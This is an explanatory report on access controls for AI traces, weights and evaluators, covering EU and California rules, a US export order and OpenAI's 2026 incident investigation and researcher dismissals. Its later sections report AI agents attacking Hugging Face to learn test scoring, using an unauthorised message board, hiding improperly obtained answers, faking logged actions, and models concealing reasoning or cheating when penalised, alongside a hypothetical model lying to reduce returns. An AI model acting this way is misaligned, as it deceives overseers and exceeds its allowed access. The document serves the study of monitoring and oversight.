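| A separate research copy | The full trace of a new attempt | The cause, if the fault happens again |
| Only counts and error numbers | One search, no errors | Nothing crashed |

Redaction could be more selective. Software can easily recognise an access key or the hidden instructions because they are the same every time, and Ruth doesn't need either to find this fault. The chain of thought is harder to filter, because a secret could appear anywhere in it and in any wording. The company has to choose between hiding all of it, as Google's method would, and relying on a filter that will miss some secrets.

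It also matters whether anyone can undo the redaction. NVIDIA's *Collecting and sanitizing logs* describes a tool that replaces names and addresses in a log and can save a map for restoring them. Anyone with both the map and the log can restore the original. On ordinary Macs, the system log shows the word "private" in place of sensitive text. The Eclectic Light Company's *Control what gets written to the log* (2026) explains how a user can install a profile that reveals this text. That helps people who debug Mac software, but according to *Logging Privacy Shenanigans* it affects only new entries. If Ruth's company used such a switch, turning it on today would not let her see the model's reasoning from yesterday.

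The summarising model has to choose what matters before anyone has complained. Its summary can also be wrong, and Ruth has no original to compare it with, so she might spend a day on a fault that exists only in the summary.

Sampling suits common faults. If the company keeps 1% of traces at random, it will almost certainly have discarded the one the shop complained about. But if the model makes the same mistake in 200 conversations, the chance that at least one survives is

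1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A thief gets only a hundredth of the traces, but a few hundred good examples might be enough to reveal how the hidden instructions work.

Short retention has a similar effect. A company that keeps traces for seven days instead of a year holds about 2% as many at any time, but an insider who copies them every week still gets them all. A trace may also be deleted before anyone complains, since the shop may not hear about the 14 days until a buyer asks about a return in the third week.

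With a research copy, a separate system that records full traces, Ruth can investigate without opening a customer's conversation. She asks it the same question, with the same version of the returns page. Models don't answer identically each time, so she may have to repeat the question. If the mistake occurs in 5% of attempts, she has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 60 attempts. The copy protects customers better than it protects the model's internals, because she can still see the chain of thought and hidden instructions. The company would need to limit who can use the copy and for how long.

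Ruth's company could combine these methods. For example, it could keep redacted traces for a month and full ones for a week, and let Ruth open a full trace only when a shop reports that conversation. For rarer faults, she could use the research copy. The company would then delete most traces before anyone read them, including some with unnoticed faults, such as a conversation with a buyer who believed the 14 days and never complained.

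## Laws and commitments that restrict staff access

Companies adopted most of the restrictions described so far voluntarily, but governments have begun to add rules. The European Union and California ask developers to protect their models against insiders, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its foreign staff access to two models.

### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", for example by making large cyberattacks easier. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on security, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They expected this part to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

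The chapter's security appendix mainly protects the weights of unreleased models. A company that signs the Code agrees to:

- explicitly authorise the people and programs that can reach the weights, and only those that need to
- require a second proof of identity from them
- check these authorisations at least every six months
- review the software that has access to the weights for flaws and leaks
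- limit how many people can use an interface that lacks extra protection, such as a cap on how much data it can send out
- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights, or might reasonably get it, and on those who could reach the systems that control access
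- train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of its personnel

The Code doesn't explain what an integrity test is, but a company might, for example, have someone pose as a recruiter and offer an employee money for a file. The appendix also counts models as possible insiders, so companies have to run them in isolated environments that the models can't easily copy themselves out of.

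METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its template for companies following the Code that the protections for weights don't apply to a model weaker than one anybody can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

### What the Code leaves to the company

The appendix doesn't specify who should approve access, how long it should last, or whether a second person must agree. An engineer could therefore have standing access for ten years, as long as someone confirms twice a year that the engineer still needs it.

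Suppose a company has authorised 400 engineers, and 40 of them move each year to jobs that don't involve the weights. If the company removes old permissions only at its six-monthly check, each of the 40 keeps access for an average of three months too long. At any given time, the number of people with access they no longer need is about

40 × 0.25 = 10.

The number would be below two with a monthly check, and close to zero with access grants that expire after a working day, which OpenAI's AccessManager could provide. The Code allows all three arrangements.

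The Code's scope is also unclear. A panel on Ruth's debugging page shows the answer an unreleased model gave to the shop's question. The panel depends on the model's weights, but she can't copy them through it. On a broad reading, the panel is an interface to the weights, so the company has to authorise her and check every six months that she still needs access. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only engineers and programs that could extract the weights. The cap on outgoing data suggests that the drafters were mostly concerned with theft of the weights.

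However it is interpreted, the security appendix doesn't mention hidden instructions, raw traces or training methods, so it has no specific rule about who may read them. A company could follow every measure for protecting weights and still let all its engineers search the repository that holds its training code.

The Code mentions the chain of thought in its appendix on testing, which is about giving people access. Teams that evaluate a model for systemic risks should get "adequate access", which may include its chain of thought, its internal calculations, its hidden instructions and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies also have to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, with some exceptions, and may take security into account when deciding what is adequate.

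*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI, criticises the Code for not defining appropriate access. The list of examples helps, but the company still decides which of them a particular test needs. Such decisions can cause disputes, as happened at OpenAI over what to share with outside evaluators.

One clause does restrict what a company can log. The company may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. With those records, the company could learn what the tests contain and train the model to pass them. A company that records everything its internal models process would need to exempt these tests or get the evaluators' permission.

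### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Act is binding, but companies may show that they comply with it in ways other than following the voluntary Code of Practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is also fairly flexible, since its introduction favours recognising alternative methods that work at least as well.

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, let it evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

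On 24 August the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security practices in response. Uuk (2026) summarises these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They apparently concern what the models did more than what staff could see.

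The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify.

Limits on staff access should be among the easier things to verify. The Commission could ask for the list of authorised people, the date of the last check, and the number of permissions the company removed. If the company checked the access of 400 engineers and removed no permissions, somebody probably approved the whole list without reading it.

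### California's disclosure rule

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year.

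According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers sabotage as well as theft, and "internal" parties include employees. But the law requires only a description, so it doesn't set a minimum number of approvals or a maximum length of access. It also doesn't require the company to say who can read traces or use debugging tools.

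Under SB 53, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. This helps outsiders hold the company to its commitments, but it also gives the company a reason to word them vaguely. For example, missing one month would break a promise to check permissions every month, but probably not a promise of "regular" checks. This incentive may partly explain why OpenAI's framework lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights without saying how many people must agree.

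### Protection for employees who report dangers

California's *SB 53* bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to stop them. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law helps employees who already have reason for concern, but access restrictions can make it harder for them to discover that a model is dangerous.

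This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth, who repairs wrong answers for shops, probably wouldn't qualify, even if she noticed something alarming in a chain of thought. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported something she believed was illegal, but a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators.

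A covered employee needs only reasonable cause for concern, not proof that the danger exists, which helps a researcher who can't open another compartment's records. But the law gives the researcher no right to see those records, so someone else has to obtain the evidence, and a manager may not want to look for it.

Audit logs can also narrow down who used the anonymous channel, because they show the few people who opened the trace a report describes. The staff who receive reports should therefore work separately from those who can search the log.

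In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that legal protections for whistleblowers had gaps. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous reports and include guidance on when someone may disclose trade secrets. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool.

### An order covering foreign staff

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to release Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

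Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed Amazon's research on Fable and also found no unusual risk.

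On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

The order may have slowed work on the problem that prompted it, because foreign employees who tested Fable's safeguards would have lost access to the model just when Anthropic needed to examine how someone had bypassed them. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published the number of employees affected.

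### Why a conversation in California can be an export

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country of nationality. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule exists because someone who learns how to build a controlled machine can take that knowledge abroad, and customs officers can't check what a person remembers.

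Suppose Ruth is a Canadian citizen working in San Francisco, and her company has a controlled training method. The rule applies to her roughly as follows:

1. A colleague opens the document and shows it to her.
2. She hasn't left California, but the law treats this as an export to Canada.
3. If exporting that technology to Canada requires a licence, the company needs one before the colleague shows her the document.
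4. Without a licence or an exception, the company has broken the law, even if she never tells anyone.

US export rules don't normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order may not have applied to employees with green cards. Fortune (2026) described it more broadly, as covering Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

The June order applied this logic to the models themselves, which makes compliance harder. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that foreign employees may also use a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or agent that sends it their requests. If the unreleased model on Ruth's debugging page were under such an order, the company would have to remove the model's panel from her version of the page. It would also have to stop its internal search assistant from passing her questions to the model, even though she might not know which model the assistant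 uses.

Even without such an order, a model's answer can contain controlled information. Just Security gives the example of testing whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. If the model succeeds, whoever runs the test may receive information that the company needs a licence to share with them.

Just Security recommends that AI companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. An ordinary access log shows which files someone opened, so it would miss information that a model produced on the spot. This is one of the few proposals that deals directly with the records of internal tools, but it would also create a large new store of secrets. For tests by outside evaluators, the company would have to reconcile this logging with the EU Code's limit on storing the evaluators' questions.

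### Nationality or need to know

A nationality rule restricts access by country of origin, while a need-to-know rule limits it to people whose tasks require the information. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are foreign, and 100 employees need a controlled model for their work, 30 of whom are foreign.

| Rule | Employees with access | Have access without needing it | Need access but don't have it |
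|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Nationality | 700 | 630 | 30 |
| Need to know | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The nationality rule leaves seven times as many people with access as the need-to-know rule, and still prevents 30 people from doing their jobs. It also doesn't block access by a citizen who has accepted a job with a rival, or by an intruder using a citizen's account.

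A government may still have reasons to consider nationality. A foreign state can put pressure on its citizens through relatives at home, and checking 1,000 people's passports is much quicker than deciding what information each of them needs. A need-to-know rule also doesn't stop a spy whose job requires the information. Adding a nationality rule to a need-to-know rule would block some of these people, but it would harm other foreign staff as much as a nationality rule alone.

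Just Security argues for examining a person's contacts and conduct instead. Defence contractors and chip makers have managed foreign employees' access this way for decades, under written "technology control plans". An AI company could check most employees only against official lists. It would ask people who query unreleased models about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, and contact with those countries' governments or citizens. It would most closely examine the few who could move raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards.

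This is fairer than a ban, though an employee who regularly visits their parents in China could still look suspicious. It also takes time, and privacy law restricts it. A company in California that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee for such a check must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get their written permission, and offer them a copy of the report. Some security specialists say these requirements make proper checks for foreign influence impossible. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part and give companies only a recommendation, but then an employee could lose access without learning why.

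Some jobs would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Existing exceptions let citizens of partner countries work with some technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. Strict rules could therefore be expensive for US companies. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them have presumably become citizens or permanent residents, so a nationality rule would affect a smaller share.

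### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight in the two-page text:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they don't, for example, break into computer systems
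- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding.

It also had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

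| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

No date says when the auditors have to finish, so a company could hire one in December and receive its first report years later.

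"Internal controls" here means controls on models, not on staff. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the four layers covers which employees may open a debugging page, read raw traces or search an audit log. The companies could include such limits in the standards due in January, but they haven't promised to.

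The accord may require companies to show these records to more people. An auditor can't tell from a description whether a company's monitoring works, and would probably want to see traces that the monitor flagged, some that it missed, and the log of what staff did next. The accord doesn't specify what auditors may see, so each company will have to negotiate this with an auditor it has chosen and pays.

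Lawmakers probably concentrate on weights because they are easy to define and because a stolen model could do harm immediately. Rules about traces are much harder to write. A trace might contain only a shop's returns policy, or it might reveal a valuable training method or the first sign that a model is deceiving its developers. A law that restricted access to all traces would protect the training method, but it could also hide the sign of deception from the people who need to see it.

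## OpenAI's reasoning records and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Under the White House accord, each company agrees with its auditor on what the auditor may see. OpenAI went through a similar negotiation in the summer of 2026, when it let outside investigators read the raw reasoning of agents that had broken into another company. About five weeks after the investigators published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for the investigation.

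The main objection to limiting access is that safety researchers need the same records a rival would like to steal, and they often need to discuss them with outsiders.

### Why companies guard raw reasoning

A model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer, including which method it tried first and how it noticed a mistake, and another model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several much smaller models on roughly 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, and they became far better at mathematics. DeepSeek used its own model, but a rival could do the same with stolen chains of thought.

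Raw reasoning can also contain text that nobody meant to publish. A model may repeat its hidden instructions while checking whether they apply, copy a customer's address, or work through a dangerous recipe before refusing to give it.

OpenAI hid these records from users when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and showed them a summary instead. It gave competitive advantage as one reason. It also said it wanted to avoid training the chain of thought to look acceptable, so that it could one day read the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people. Reasoning without that training is unsuitable to show customers, so the secrecy partly served safety, though this benefit depends on somebody being allowed to read the records.

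### What an answer can hide

Ruth has so far assumed that the model told the shop's buyers "14 days" by mistake. Suppose the chain of thought shows that the model read the policy correctly, worked out that the shop rates it on how few returns it gets, and decided to say 14. The buyer sees the same answer either way. A clearer returns page might fix the problem if the model was confused, but if it was lying, the company has to find out what else it lies about.

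Researchers call a model "monitorable" if someone who reads its reasoning can tell what it is doing and why. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training. A second model caught the cheating much more reliably when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it learned to leave those thoughts out and went on cheating.

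A model's reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model behaved well, though a chain of thought that plans a deception is still good evidence of misbehavior.

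Two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were lead authors on a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It argued that models have to write out their steps to solve hard problems, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. Developers could lose that chance by changing how they train or design their models.

By September 2026, some of the ability to monitor OpenAI's models by reading their reasoning seemed to be gone. A letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) says OpenAI disclosed at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model was "less monitorable", and that it showed signs of concealing its thinking when it knew someone was watching. Richard Blumenthal, a US senator, also asked about "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats its internal calculations before it writes anything. More of the reasoning then takes place in numbers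 that people can't easily read. The dismissed researchers refer only to "supposed" new architectures, so it isn't clear how much of the loss in monitorability this design explains. If more reasoning does move out of the text, a company could hand over every reasoning trace it has and investigators might still not learn why a model acted as it did.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had organised themselves on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

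OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw chain of thought of one agent
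- a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the material (they used roughly $400,000 worth)

They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and several times got it. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut that model down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

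OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both activities were out of scope, as was whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

The visit was supposed to last two days. For the first two periods, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in their draft reports. OpenAI then invited them back for a third period and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. A search for signs of intrusion would tend to miss agents that read the board and did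 something else, so the company's choice of search terms can shape the findings even if the company isn't deliberately hiding anything.

The raw reasoning was clearly useful because it showed that some agents aimed to hide that they had obtained a test answer improperly. One considered deleting its messages and wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." An ordinary log might have shown a deleted file but not the reason for deleting it. The logs were also less trustworthy than usual, because agents had faked some recorded actions in about 7% of transcripts. All the fakes that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

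There was far too much material to read. If three people read for ten hours a day at 250 words a minute, then in six days they get through

3 × 6 × 10 × 60 × 250 = 2.7 million words,

or about 3.6 million tokens. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens each, so the team could have read perhaps one of them in full.

They therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was the other model in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents, so copies of a model under investigation were sorting the evidence. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have, and they did find misleading summaries. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description, and the analysis didn't explicitly call this deceptive. An investigator with only the summary would have missed the deception, which is a good argument against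 offering summaries in place of raw traces.

The team estimated that its records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week of the attack, which seems like good coverage for an incident this large. The records also omit the months before and the days after, and those gaps matter more.

### Thirty snippets for the public

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the terms of the engagement. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

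This arrangement separates permission to read the reasoning from permission to publish it. It protects the reasoning fairly well, because thirty excerpts are useless for training a model, while 1,300 full transcripts would be worth stealing. But the public can't compare a paraphrase with the original or check whether the thirty excerpts are typical.

METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it depends on companies inviting it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from allowing such investigations affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane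 crash.

### Questions from Congress

On 10 August, before METR's report appeared, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in asking OpenAI for more information, including the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)). OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred him to its own presentation and blog post, METR's findings, and reports by other companies.

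Casar (2026) called this insufficient. He wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He also listed questions that OpenAI hadn't answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI told Casar and Representative Doris Matsui that its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically. At the time, automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity themselves if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

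Casar is right that the investigators saw only what OpenAI offered. But publishing the full logs would give every rival the raw reasoning and might show attackers weaknesses in other companies' systems. METR's report leaves out some search terms because they name outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Congress could instead ask to read the logs in confidence, though OpenAI would have to trust the people who read them.

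In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused METR or Redwood any information, why it had limited the period, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs of the agents' instructions for the whole operation. METR's report answers some of these questions, including why the dates were chosen. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system that later hosted the message board, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. Blumenthal wanted answers by 24 September, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

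### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a separate account for each of them in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

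Korbak was METR's technical contact. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He considered close communication with the investigators essential to building trust.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

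Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for its 1 September article about Astra's design. They point out that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

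OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the violations a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics and didn't connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. But Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, though he has nothing in writing.

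Later in the month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators, were set to delete messages automatically. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

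On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and urged it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to this letter either.

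### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

Both sides' statements could be literally true. Suppose Balesni removed the details he thought sensitive from a document and sent the rest to another company. He could honestly say that he shared nothing confidential, while OpenAI could say that the whole document was confidential until somebody with authority had cleared it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed:

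- what information it believes left the company, and who received it
- which policies the researchers broke, and whether those policies existed in writing at the time
- whether it found confidential text in the chats or inferred a leak from the missing messages
- why it chose dismissal over a warning, particularly for Wang, if her account is accurate

A company has some good reasons for such silence, since describing a leaked design would leak it further and former employees have a right to privacy. But OpenAI could name the policies without revealing any secrets.

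The deleted messages are weak evidence either way, since many people who care about privacy set their messages to delete, and so would someone passing on secrets. The deletions also left the researchers without records that might have cleared them. OpenAI had reason to be nervous at the time because its staff had found the hidden recorder in the executive conference room around 30 September, but no public information connects the two cases.

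The public evidence neither establishes retaliation nor rules it out. Either way, the effect on other staff may be much the same. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders or a misdirected email, but not which rule they broke, will probably avoid anything similar, which could include answering an investigator's question. Korbak and colleagues write that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak, though they aren't neutral witnesses because they were the ones dismissed.

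### Writing the rules down

The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Fairly ordinary rules would have prevented much of this dispute:

| What happened, by the researchers' account | A rule that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Korbak discussed the investigation with METR while policies were changing | A dated list of what the contact may discuss, and a named person who decides doubtful cases |
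| Balesni removed sensitive details himself | A second person approves the edited version, and the company keeps a copy of what it sent |
| The researchers used private chats with disappearing messages | The company provides an encrypted channel that keeps records, and staff use it for all work with assessors |
| Wang kept access to an executive's email | Delegated access ends on a set date unless the executive renews it |

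The last row is an example of the familiar problem of standing access. Like Ruth's debugging page, Wang's inbox mixed what she needed with what she shouldn't have seen.

Written rules can also make an investigation worse if approvals are slow. METR's team had six days on site, or 60 hours at ten hours a day. If each answer had taken four hours to approve, and each question had depended on the previous answer, 15 questions would have used up the whole visit. Approving topics in advance avoids most of that delay, because staff then need a decision only for questions outside the list. Somebody should be available to make that decision within an hour.

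The rules should protect employees as well as restrict them. If Korbak had received approval to tell METR something and OpenAI later regretted the disclosure, the person who approved it should have been held responsible. Whistleblower law is a poor substitute for such rules because California's list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include outside evaluators.

### Levels of access for outside evaluators

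With an agreed scale of access, companies and evaluators would not have to start each negotiation from scratch. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI with Google's support, proposes such a scale based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator asks a model questions and sees only its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, design, training data and development documents.

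These definitions don't mention raw reasoning, which seems to belong between the first two levels. It is text that the model writes, but ordinary users can't see it. For the shop's wrong answer, the levels might work like this:

| Access | What an evaluator could learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often the model says 14 days | Answers that any customer could collect |
| Black-box with raw reasoning | Whether it seems to have misread the policy or misled the buyer | Reasoning that a rival could train on |
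| Grey-box | Whether its internal calculations fit the reasoning it wrote | Clues to the model's design |
| White-box | Which training examples may have taught it to do this | Weights and training methods |

For serious incidents, it probably makes sense for an evaluator to start with the raw reasoning. If evaluators start with black-box access and request more only when the answers leave a specific question open, they may not know there is anything to ask about, because they haven't seen the reasoning.

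Hurel and colleagues go beyond the three levels with a framework that sets six types of access against seven categories of risk, such as model theft, accidental exposure and "access persistence", which presumably means access that outlasts the evaluation. They suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Dividing responsibility this way is useful because it stops a developer from treating every risk as a reason to refuse access.

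The three access levels suit tests of a working model better than investigations of past incidents. METR's team received over a thousand raw transcripts, which is more than black-box access provides, but couldn't ask the main model any questions, which black-box access allows. For an incident, the scale also needs to cover which records investigators get, from what dates, and who selects them.

### Viewing rooms and contracts

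A company can let investigators read raw traces without letting them take the files away. The investigators work in a secure viewing room on the company's computers, leave their phones outside, and have their notes checked before they go. METR's investigation was already close to this, since the team worked on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication.

Investigators also need good analysis tools in the room, or they won't get through the material. OpenAI first allowed METR 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-5.6 Sol and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. Letting investigators bring in another developer's model would be better still, because they wouldn't have to rely on one that took part in the incident. OpenAI might object to showing its models' raw reasoning to a competitor's model. An open model running on a computer without an internet connection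 would avoid that problem, though it might be less capable.

Investigators will still remember what they read, so the company also needs a confidentiality agreement and investigators who would lose their reputations by breaking it.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Korbak and colleagues fear that the company will use their dismissal to retreat from that commitment. If OpenAI goes ahead, evaluators could get individual accounts, time-bound permissions and audit logs like anyone else. But the company shouldn't use those logs to study the evaluators' tests, and each evaluator's contract should say what happens if the company wants to end access early, so that it can't remove a critic as quickly as it took away Korbak's badge.

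A contract could also have fixed some weaknesses in METR's terms. It could have let investigators extend the period covered if evidence pointed outside it, as the message boards from May did. It could have limited redactions to listed categories, such as training methods and other companies' secrets, and sent disputes to a neutral expert allowed to read the original text. It could also have let the investigators choose which excerpts to publish, up to an agreed number.

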